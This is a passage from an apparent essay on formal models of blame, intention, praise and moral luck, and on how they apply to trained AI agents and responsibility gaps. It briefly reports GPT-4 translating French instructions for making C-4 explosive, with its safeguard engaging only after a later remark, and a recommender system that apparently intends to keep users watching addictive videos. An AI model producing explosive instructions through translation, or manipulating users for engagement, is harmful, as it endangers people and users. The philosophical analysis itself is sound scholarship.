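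Blame in this sense is always for a particular outcome. In another of the paper's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five of them will die anyway and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. If the agent leaves the lever alone, their degree of blameworthiness is zero for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, 0.8 for the sixth. An agent is blameworthy for φ only if another act would have made φ itself less likely, even if that other act was better overall.

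The same feature leads to an awkward result in the ordinary trolley problem. Pulling the lever is certain to kill the man on the side track, and leaving it alone is certain to spare him, so the bystander who pulls it to save five people has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. They say that what they call "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible", and they use intention to distinguish the bystander from a murderer.

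### What the modeller chooses

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their formula leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. They call the size of the discount for cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. The modeller also partly determines which variables count as costs.

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a program that learns probabilities and utilities from data and then applies the formula. They define the cost of an act as the negative of its expected utility, so other people's lives count too. This changes the result for the bystander. Suppose each survivor is worth one unit. Pulling the lever leaves five people alive and costs −5, while leaving it alone leaves one alive and costs −1. Leaving it alone therefore costs 4 units more. With N = 6, the degree for the man's death falls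 from 1 to (6 − 4)/6, or about 0.33.

Hammond and Belle also tested the program on 360 answers from a small survey about trolley problems. In one scenario, a hundred people are on the main track, and the bystander cannot tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or the bystander's own family. Hammond and Belle raised the probability that they are family from 0.3 to 0.6:

| | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.6 |
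|---|---|---|
| Blame for the family's deaths after flipping the switch | 0.264 | 0.554 |
| Blame for the hundred deaths after doing nothing | 0.153 | 0.110 |

Both changes are in the expected direction, but the sizes are harder to defend, because letting a hundred people die gets less blame than diverting the trolley towards people who are probably strangers. These figures use N = 1. Hammond and Belle set N at 1.1 times the lowest value allowed for another comparison. They tested whether blame was zero where it should be and higher where it should be higher. They doubt that anyone could measure how correct a score is, at least without an extensive survey of human opinion.

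A later adaptation, *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), treats efficiency as a kind of cost. It compares an act with a single reference action and discounts the blame by the improvement in efficiency. Under a rule like this, the more time a hospital saves by replacing a careful check with a quicker, riskier one, the less it is to blame for the resulting deaths. That may be fair in some cases, but the blame can depend heavily on what goes into the discount.

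The modeller also decides whose probabilities to use. Someone who drives home after drinking several bottles of beer may honestly believe that an accident is very unlikely. Suppose he puts the chance of hitting a pedestrian at 1 in 10,000, a sober observer puts it at 1 in 100, and the chance is zero if he leaves the car behind. Ignoring cost, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.0001 on his own figures and 0.01 on the observer's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we clearly should not use the driver's own figures here. They say the same of a doctor who neglects to read a drug's warnings. But they expect people to disagree about what a reasonable person's probabilities and utilities would be, and the definition can be applied with whichever ones the modeller supplies.

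Even the observer's figure of 0.01 may seem low for a drunk driver who kills someone. The figure would be the same if he got home safely, because the definition uses only probabilities from before the act.

Ignorance can also be modelled without probabilities. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) analyses an example in which a man gives his daughter a chocolate bar that might be poisoned. He is ignorant of the danger if it exists in the actual world but in none of the worlds he considers possible, and this ignorance fully excuses him. If he hears on the news that the chocolate might be poisoned, he is no longer ignorant and loses the excuse. Probabilities allow for intermediate cases. If the father thought there was a 5% chance that the bar would kill his daughter and gave it to her anyway, his degree of blame would be 0.05 by his own estimate.

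### Avoiding the outcome and avoiding causing it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely, whereas Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, ask whether the agent could have chosen a course of action less likely to *cause* it. By a cause they mean a NESS condition, which is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions for the outcome. Their question applies whether or not the agent can control the outcome itself.

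The alternative must also be reasonable. A bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that the teller could have stopped only by seriously risking death. This requirement has a similar effect to the cost discount for Bob, except that an alternative is either reasonable or not, while N allows degrees.

In an earlier version of their theory, Braham and van Hees (2009, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*) compare an agent's strategies by their *avoidance potential*. This is the number of feasible situations in which the agent follows the strategy and is not a cause of the outcome. A situation is feasible if the other people involved might rationally act as they do in it. Roughly, an agent who caused the outcome is responsible for it if some reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the strategy they chose.

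They apply this to two snipers who both shoot the same victim. Sniper 2 would have fired whatever Sniper 1 did, so he fires in every feasible situation. If Sniper 1 fires too, he is a cause of the death, so firing has an avoidance potential of 0. If he holds his fire, he is not a cause, so holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. Sniper 1 is therefore responsible, even though he could not have saved the victim.

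If Sniper 1 knows that Sniper 2 will fire, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives the opposite answer. The victim is certain to die whether or not Sniper 1 fires, so δ = 1 − 1 = 0. Beckers extends the case to a firing squad of ten trained soldiers, each of whom is sure that the others will shoot. Every soldier has a degree of zero, so the formula makes nobody responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

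Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a similar result with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones poisons Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and if Jones had not used the poison, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If the probabilities make Black certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he intended it. They compare this to voting for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They add that nobody can be certain of this, so in practice the degree will be above zero.

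But the degree may be barely above zero. Suppose each soldier in the firing squad thinks that each of the others has a 1% chance of missing, independently. The chance that all nine miss is 0.01⁹, so the degree for a soldier who fires is about one in a billion billion, which seems hardly better than zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves find it "somewhat disconcerting" that the formula gives low individual scores to fishermen who together destroy a fish stock.

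So Braham and van Hees seem to have the better condition for the firing squad. Beckers's bombing case is designed to show that it fails elsewhere. Two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators. Let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the switches are on, and let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be 1 if the detonators work. The bomb explodes if any of them does:

D₁ = S₁ ∧ ¬S₂

D₂ = S₂ ∧ ¬S₁

D₃ = S₁

B = D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ D₃

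The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1. There are four possible cases:

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Working detonators | Is the second assassin's choice a cause of the explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on (0.6) | on | D₃ | no |
| off (0.4) | on | D₂ | yes |
| on (0.6) | off | D₁ and D₃ | yes |
| off (0.4) | off | none | there is no explosion |

If the second assassin turns on switch 2, the bomb is certain to explode, but he will be a cause only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. If he leaves switch 2 off, the chance of an explosion is 0.6, and he will be a cause if it happens, because leaving the switch off makes D₁ work. Turning the switch on therefore makes an explosion more likely but makes him less likely to cause one.

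The second assassin turns his switch on, the first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin is plainly responsible, but Braham and van Hees's condition implies that he isn't, because he chose the option less likely to make him a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, ignoring cost, gives him a degree of blameworthiness of 0.4.

The example depends on the third row of the table, where the second assassin leaves his switch off and still counts as a cause of an explosion that D₃ would have produced anyway. Beckers shows that the NESS, modified Halpern-Pearl and counterfactual NESS definitions all give this result. Someone who rejected that result could keep Braham and van Hees's condition, because leaving the switch off would then have no chance of causing the explosion, but they would need a different definition of causation.

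Beckers instead combines the two conditions and gives priority to the probability of the outcome. An agent who does a is responsible for φ if a caused φ, by the counterfactual NESS definition, and the agent believed that some alternative a′ was available for which either

- φ was less likely with a′ than with a, or
- φ was equally likely with both, but a′ was less likely to *cause* φ.

The first clause covers the bomber. The second covers the firing squad, because a soldier who does not shoot leaves the victim's chance of survival unchanged but does not cause the death.

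Beckers turns this into a degree of responsibility by adding the two differences together. From the alternatives that make the outcome least likely, take the one that is least likely to cause it, and call it a″. If a caused φ and the agent is responsible, the degree is

[Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ))

where α is the weight given to causing. The bomber's degree is 0.4, because the second difference is negative and counts as zero. For a soldier who is certain to be a cause of a death that is certain anyway, the first difference is 0 and the second is 1, so the degree is α. How responsible the soldiers are thus depends entirely on a number that the modeller picks. A lone killer who is sure of success has a degree of 1 + α, so the scale does not stop at 1.

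The degree of responsibility also depends on what each agent expects the other to do. Suppose one assassin almost always shoots and the other almost never does, but this time both shoot and kill the victim. The reliable assassin is more responsible because he expected the victim to live if he held fire, while the unreliable one expected the victim to die anyway. Beckers's formula doesn't account for cost. Bob is responsible for Tom's death under the formula if he knew he could prevent it, but whether he is to *blame* is a separate question.

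### Intention

A bystander who diverts the trolley and a murderer who pushes a man under it may both have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a death, but the bystander did not intend it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, roughly, an agent intended an outcome if they would not have acted had the act been unable to affect it. The test assumes that agents maximize their expected utility.

More exactly, an agent who does a intends to affect a set of variables O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

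- if the variables in O′ were fixed at the values that a would give them, some other act would be at least as good for the agent as a, and
- no smaller part of O′ has this property.

Suppose that each death in the trolley problem has a utility of −1, so pulling the lever gives −1. If the man on the side track were going to die whatever happened, leaving the lever alone would give −6, so the bystander would still pull it. This means the bystander did not intend the man's death. If the five were instead going to survive whatever happened, leaving the lever alone would give 0, which is better than −1, so the bystander would not pull it. The bystander therefore intended to save the five.

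In the loop version, where the trolley stops only because it hits the man, whether the bystander intended to kill him depends on the model's variables. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, and the death is what stops the trolley, then holding the death fixed also saves the five and leaves no reason to pull the lever, so the bystander intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is right for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving. The *doctrine of double effect* is an old moral rule that permits an act with bad effects only if the agent does not intend them, as an end or as a means, and the good effects outweigh them. A modeller can therefore change whether the rule permits pulling the lever in the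 loop by changing the variables.

The set O′ is needed because people can have more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, and the risk of going to jail lowers Louis's utility by 10 units.

In the first version, Louis gains 100 units if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death, so planting the bomb is worth 90. Not planting it would be worth 100 if Rufus were going to die anyway, but 0 if only Sibella were. Louis intends to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

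In the second version, Louis gains 50 units from each death. If only Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 50, and Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. The same is true with the names reversed. Testing one victim at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. If both deaths were fixed, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, more than the 90 he gets from planting it. The two deaths together form the smallest set that changes his choice when fixed, so he intends both.

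The modeller also has to choose the *reference set*, the other acts used in the comparison. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 unit to him, and either program costs 1 unit to run. He picks the first, which is worth 8 units after the cost. If the reference set includes the second program, then under the test he intended to support only the schools, because if 5 schools were guaranteed he would switch to the second program and get 9. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, then under the test he intended to support both, which is the sensible answer.

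Comparing an act with doing nothing can also miss part of what someone intended. Suppose someone can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, and chooses to save George. This person values each life at 10 units and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George comes to 9 (10 − 1), and saving the other two comes to 8.5 (20 − 10.5 − 1). Compared with doing nothing, the person intended only to save George. To find that the person also intended to protect the shoes, the reference set has to include saving Tom and Jim, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the "moral" choice. Determining what the person intended can therefore depend on a prior judgment, built into the model, about what the person ought to have done.

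### The intentions of trained agents

This test requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to determine from a trained neural network. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises the definition and adds a version that uses only behaviour.

Ward and colleagues object mainly to the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which determines *which* value of a variable the agent intended. That step picks the best value that the agent considers possible. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, since the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. It fails in their example of an algorithm that recommends videos and earns reward for the time a user spends watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the highest reward. The algorithm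 can't influence whether the user falls asleep, yet by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

Ward and colleagues fix an outcome only in some settings of the background conditions, and require that set to be as small as possible. When the user is awake, the algorithm shows addictive videos to keep the user watching, so it intends that outcome. When the user is asleep, the algorithm can't change the outcome, so it doesn't intend it. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent who intentionally causes an outcome is always an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world.

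Like the earlier definition, this one excludes side effects that the agent knew about. Under this definition, a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car. Lawyers call this *direct intent*, and use *indirect intent* for a broader notion that includes side effects the agent was almost certain would happen. A penalty for directly intended harm alone would not penalise the man for destroying the car.

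In the behavioural version of the definition, an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, it intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities when the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and switches policy only for a strict gain.

Researchers applied the test for intention to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it,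 so it intended to get the coin.

They also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user to seek help.

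Another result shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once the user was certain to know how anyway. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, in which case GPT-4 had not intended to teach the user. Or GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions all along, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case the intention may have been real. We can't tell from the behaviour alone which explanation is right, because the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge.

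### Praise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why praise for a good outcome cannot use the same formula as blame for a bad one. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, and compared with that alternative, doing nothing raised Tom's chance of living from 0 to 1. If all acts are costless, the formula gives Bob a degree of 1 for Tom's survival, so he would deserve full praise for not committing murder.

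The problem comes from taking the maximum over alternatives. When an outcome is bad, the maximum depends on the best chance the agent had to prevent it, and someone who passed up that chance without a good excuse seems open to blame. When an outcome is good, the maximum depends on the most effective way the agent could have spoiled it. Such a way nearly always exists, so nearly everyone would deserve praise for nearly everything that goes well.

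Praise therefore compares the act with a single *default action*, a₀, which is the standard or expected thing to do. The default is often to do nothing, but for a lifeguard on duty it might be to watch the water. If Bob's default is to leave Tom alone, then δ(a, a₀) = 0 when he does so, and he earns no praise for it.

Cost works the other way round too. It reduces blame for not acting but increases praise for acting, since people especially admire those who risk their lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want praise to rise towards 1 as the act becomes more costly than the default. The formula they print goes above 1 whenever the act costs more than the default, but they say that other functions would do. One that works is

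δ + (1 − δ) × [c(a) − c(a₀)] / M

where M is larger than any difference in cost. If a rescue raises someone's chance of survival by 0.5 and its extra cost is half of M, the rescuer's degree of praise is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

To deserve praise for a good outcome, the agent must also have intended it, although people can be to blame for bad outcomes that they did not intend. Praise takes into account only the cost of the least costly act that would have been at least as effective. A rescuer who swims through a storm when there was a boat at hand gets credit only for the effort that using the boat would have taken.

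## Luck and control

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a drunk driver the same degree of blameworthiness whether he kills a pedestrian or gets home safely. But if he kills someone, people blame him for the death and a court may convict him of manslaughter, whereas he has committed a much smaller offence if the pavement happens to be empty. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when a person is open to moral judgment for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control.

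### The two drivers

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel raised the problem in a pair of articles in 1976. Suppose two equally reckless drivers run the same red light. A child steps out in front of one of them and dies, while the road in front of the other is clear. Three plausible claims about them conflict:

1. Two people deserve the same moral judgment if the only differences between them are due to factors beyond their control.
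2. The only difference between the drivers is whether a child stepped out, which neither controlled.
3. The driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

The first claim follows from the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines this as the principle that we can morally judge people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The principle explains many ordinary excuses. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her.

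Nagel (1979) argues in *Moral Luck* that the third claim is more than a passing feeling, because people can tell in advance how the verdict will depend on the result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as he rushes back upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has only been careless if it hasn't.

Luck in outcomes affects blame only when a person is already at fault. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel *agent-regret*, which a bystander would not feel, and may want to make amends. Nagel does not count this as moral luck, because the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. Where there is some fault, Nagel suggests that overall culpability corresponds to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can only be a rough guide, because a literal product would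 give zero blame to a reckless driver who hits nobody.

Even if we drop the third claim and judge both drivers by their choices, luck still affects the judgment, because choices depend on luck too. In *Moral Luck*, Khoury gives the example of two equally corrupt judges, only one of whom is ever offered a bribe. Judging them by their characters has the same problem, since character depends on genes and upbringing. Nagel concludes that the area of genuine agency shrinks "to an extensionless point", and that in a sense the problem has no solution.

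### Three replies

One reply is that blame depends only on the choice. David Enoch defended this view in 2019 with the example of a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We judge the coach's decision by the odds at the time, and a miss does not make it irrational. Enoch argues that we have reason to judge moral choices in the same way, because how well someone chooses in their circumstances predicts their future conduct better than a single result does.

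People who think luck shouldn't affect blame have to explain why a careless driver who causes harm seems worse than an equally careless driver who doesn't. Observers rarely know exactly how careless someone was, so they may treat a bad result as evidence of a bad choice. In some experiments, people who compare the two kinds of case side by side tend to blame both agents equally, which supports this explanation.

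Matt Talbert argued in 2024 that neither causal contribution nor outcome affects the degree of blame. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim. In one version either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in another it took both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of causation disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger causal contribution. Yet someone who switched theories would not change their mind about how blameworthy the assassins are. If Talbert is right, a penalty for blameworthiness could be written without a definition of actual cause, although working out *what* each assassin is responsible for would still require one.

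Michael Zimmerman uses that distinction to reply that luck changes the *scope* of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) but not its *degree*. Only the unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but both drivers are equally blameworthy. Zimmerman applies this to every kind of luck. Suppose George shoots Henry over an insult. Georg would freely have shot Henrik over his insults, but he is deaf and never heard them. On his view, Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible for. Khoury objects that each of us would have done nearly any act, good or bad, in some circumstances, so this view makes everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. Applying the distinction only to results avoids this problem, but requires a reason for stopping there.

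Other philosophers reject the Control Principle and hold that outcomes affect how much blame a person deserves. Michael Moore points out that we feel more guilt when we cause harm, and more resentment towards others who cause it. He argues that the best explanation is that people who cause harm are more blameworthy. Robert Hartman compares three would-be killers. One sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one hits the victim. Hartman argues that if the one who hits the bird deserves more blame than the one who sneezes, then by analogy the one who hits the victim deserves more blame than the one who hits the bird. Critics answer that the one who sneezes is just as blameworthy as the one who fires.

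Michael Otsuka replaces the Control Principle with the weaker principle that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, but a reckless driver could have avoided all blame by driving safely, so the dog's death can add to the blame. This principle fits the ordinary practice of blaming people well, but it leaves open how much blame a bad result should add.

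Under Beckers's formula, only the driver who killed the child has any degree of responsibility for a death, but that degree depends on what he believed beforehand.

### Blame without an alternative

Under the related *principle of alternate possibilities*, a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) supports it with the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. If someone had brainwashed Kurt so that he had to steal it, blaming him would no longer seem appropriate.

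Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. In the original version of his story, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his own involvement. He knows that Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other, so he waits and watches. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him do it, by a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. In fact, Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

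Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted just as he would have without Black, so he seems no less responsible. Frankfurt argues that coercion excuses people only when they act *because* of it. The brainwashing caused Kurt's theft, whereas Black's plan did not affect what Jones did.

The best-known reply, from Robert Kane and David Widerker, concerns how reliably the twitch indicates what Jones will decide. Cain (2014) says philosophers generally consider it the most pressing objection to examples of this kind. If the twitch guarantees the decision, something has already determined what Jones will decide, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the twitch does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided the other way, so he had an alternative.

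Another objection is that Jones could at least have given a different sign. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt answers that such a "flicker" of an alternative is not a morally significant action, since it comes before the decision and does not result from deliberation.

Suppose that, during an agent's training, Black makes some harm certain whatever the agent decides. If the reward function penalizes the harm, the agent receives the same penalty either way, so training gives it no reason to decide better. Penalizing the agent's own decision would give it one.

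### Penalising acts and penalising results

Suppose a reckless act causes harm once in 100 times. As with the drug that killed one patient in a hundred, a designer can deduct 100 points for each harm or 1 point for each act, and the expected penalty is the same. But an agent has to learn from the penalties it actually receives, and a penalty on the harm arrives only about once in 100 acts. The chance of performing the act *n* times without any penalty is 0.99ⁿ:

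| Number of reckless acts | Chance of no penalty so far |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Suppose the reckless act also saves time worth half a point. The agent then loses half a point on average each time, so it should avoid the act. But after 100 tries, more than a third of agents would have gained 50 points without a penalty, and would have seen recklessness only rewarded. Luck can also mislead an agent about a careful act. An act that causes harm once in 10,000 times has an expected penalty of only a hundredth of a point, but an agent that causes harm on its first try loses 100 points.

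With enough experience, luck has little effect on the average penalty. Over 10,000 reckless acts, an agent can expect about 100 harms, give or take 10, so the average penalty will be close to 1 point per act. An agent in a simulation can run 10,000 red lights, which no human driver does. Outside a simulation, the agent would have to cause about 100 real harms to learn the risk this accurately.

A penalty on the act gives the same signal every time and can discourage the agent before anyone gets hurt. But somebody has to recognise recklessness and estimate the risk. A judge who puts the risk at 1 in 250 will set the penalty at 0.4 points, and an agent that gains 0.5 points from the act will keep doing it. A penalty on the harm needs no estimate, because the harm, and therefore the penalty, occurs at the true rate.

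Otsuka's principle suggests deducting 100 points for harm only if the act was reckless. A careful agent that caused harm through bad luck would lose no points. But the penalty would still be rare, and someone or something would still have to judge whether the act was reckless.

American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes. Henning Jensen gives a practical reason for blaming a negligent driver less when no harm results. Everyone takes some risks, and blaming people for all of them would demand an impossibly high standard of care.

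### Whether a trained agent has enough control

Whichever penalty the designer chooses, the agent has no say in it. In a 2026 talk, Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that agents of this kind therefore cannot truly be morally responsible for what they do. The argument goes as follows:

1. A designer, or biology, fixes the reward function before learning begins.
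2. An agent that knows the value of its actions and makes no mistakes will choose only what the reward function favours. If cheese earns 10 points and grapes earn none, the agent might get grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it cannot knowingly and competently choose them over cheese.
3. The agent cannot learn a better reward function, because the reward function is the standard that determines what counts as successful learning.
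4. So an agent with a bad reward function can neither knowingly and competently do good nor learn to want to, and it is not responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada considers several ways to escape this conclusion. Adding randomness only makes the agent less predictable. An agent that chose among several reward functions would need a higher-level reward function to rank them, and the designer would have to set that one. Rewarding agents for "whatever morality requires" helps only those that happen to receive that reward function, and others might receive one for "whatever your selfish interests require".

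Sripada argues that experience does not correct a bad reward function the way evidence corrects bad starting beliefs. Learning changes the agent's policy, which is the counterpart of beliefs in this comparison. The reward function corresponds to the rule for scoring how accurate beliefs are, and evidence does not change that rule.

Frankfurt's example does not refute this argument, because the reward function, unlike Black, helps to explain what the agent does. A more promising objection is that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Sripada calls it an open empirical question whether people learn in this way, and accepts that the argument would excuse them too if they do. Many philosophers hold that people have enough control to be responsible if they can recognise good reasons and act on them, whatever made them that way. But an agent that cares only about cheese probably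 cannot act on moral reasons.

Step 2 also describes an ideal agent. Real agents can learn something other than what the reward function favours, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to head for the end of the level. But such a mistake hardly gives an agent more control over what it does.

The cheese-seeking agent meets Beckers's lower bar for control because its choices result from its correct operation, so on that view a bad reward function is no excuse. Meeting this bar is enough to distinguish the agent's actions from a malfunction, but it is less clear that it is enough for the agent to deserve blame, and Sripada denies that it is.

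### The responsibility gap and the point of blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for harm that a machine causes. A machine that keeps learning can act in ways that its makers and operators could neither predict nor prevent, so they lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. If the machine cannot be responsible either, the result is what Matthias called a *responsibility gap*.

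In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) reject the idea that opaque machines make responsibility unclear. They point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause, yet people are still responsible for decisions about design and use. Otsuka's principle supports them, since a company that releases a machine it knows to be unpredictable takes a risk it could have avoided. A responsibility gap would then remain only where releasing the machine was reasonable.

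In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that it can make sense to blame a machine even if it is not blameworthy. They ask what blame does for people and whether blaming a machine could do the same. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

Blaming the car can change its behaviour if its software can learn from the blame. In some ways this could work better than blaming people, because a well-designed machine would not suffer from weakness of will or respond by blaming someone else. Blame also lets pedestrians protest, show which standards they care about, and discuss what the car did wrong. They can do this even if the car doesn't understand, just as people can condemn slaveholders who died long ago. People can also blame the car by trusting it less or no longer using it.

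Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame could serve as retribution against a machine, because blame probably cannot harm it. But this also weakens the usual objection to undeserved blame, which is that it harms its target unfairly. They conclude only that there is a reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. The argument depends on the machine having no experiences that blame could make worse. They think this is plausible for current and near-future systems.

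One reason against blaming a machine is that its designer or owner may then escape blame. Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny necessary care, knew that it had a 90% error rate, and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions.

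Killoran and Park hold that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they treat public anger at these systems as evidence of where people and institutions have failed. Complaints that nobody understands a system suggest that its makers have not explained it well enough, and complaints that nobody could overrule it suggest that an institution has given it too much authority.

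## Dividing responsibility among several agents

In the UnitedHealth case, an algorithm, the reviewers who worked with it and the company that deployed it may all have contributed to the same harm. A definition of causation can at best identify which of them were causes. A court that divides damages, or a designer who divides a penalty among several machines, also needs to know how much responsibility each bears. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the *problem of many hands*.

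### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern measure how close an act came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. If the act was a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

If it was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five voters had switched sides, the count would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In a 1001–0 victory, k = 500 and the degree is 1/501.

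When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. This assumes that Billy cannot miss. If the modeller includes the possibility that he misses, Suzy's degree rises to 1.

These degrees do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 for the eleven voters in the 11–0 election and to 6 for the six majority voters in the 6–5 election. A judge would have to rescale them before using them to split a fine.

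Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a 1/10 chance of having the live bullets.

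For Beckers's firing squad, in which all ten rifles are loaded, the measure also gives a better answer than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. It gives each soldier a degree of responsibility of 1/10 instead of zero, because the other nine would have to hold their fire before that soldier became decisive. However, Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They say that Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he did wrong also requires considering what else he could have done.

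### Blaming the group

Friedenberg and Halpern begin *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) with a case of overfishing. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish anyway, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out.

The fishermen as a group could have saved the lake, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conceded that their formula gives each fisherman almost no blame. His beliefs were not unreasonable either, since his prediction came true. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives him a degree of responsibility of only 1/91, because ninety of the other fishermen would have to hold back before his choice became decisive.

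Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to calculate the blame for the group first. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, and they discount the answer for cost as before:

group blame = δ × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

Here δ is the reduction in the outcome's probability, and N again controls how much cost matters. The group's degree is the highest value over all the ways in which it could have coordinated. The fishermen might have lobbied for catch limits, for example, or paid for sensors on the boats. Modelling the lobbying would be very hard, so the modeller assigns a cost to each result that coordination could have achieved. The group's degree does not depend on whether the fishermen wanted to coordinate. It is close to 0 if no two of them spoke the same language, because the cost would have been enormous, and high if they could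 have imposed an effective fine at low cost.

The next step is to divide this figure among the members. Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions:

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the members does not change their shares.
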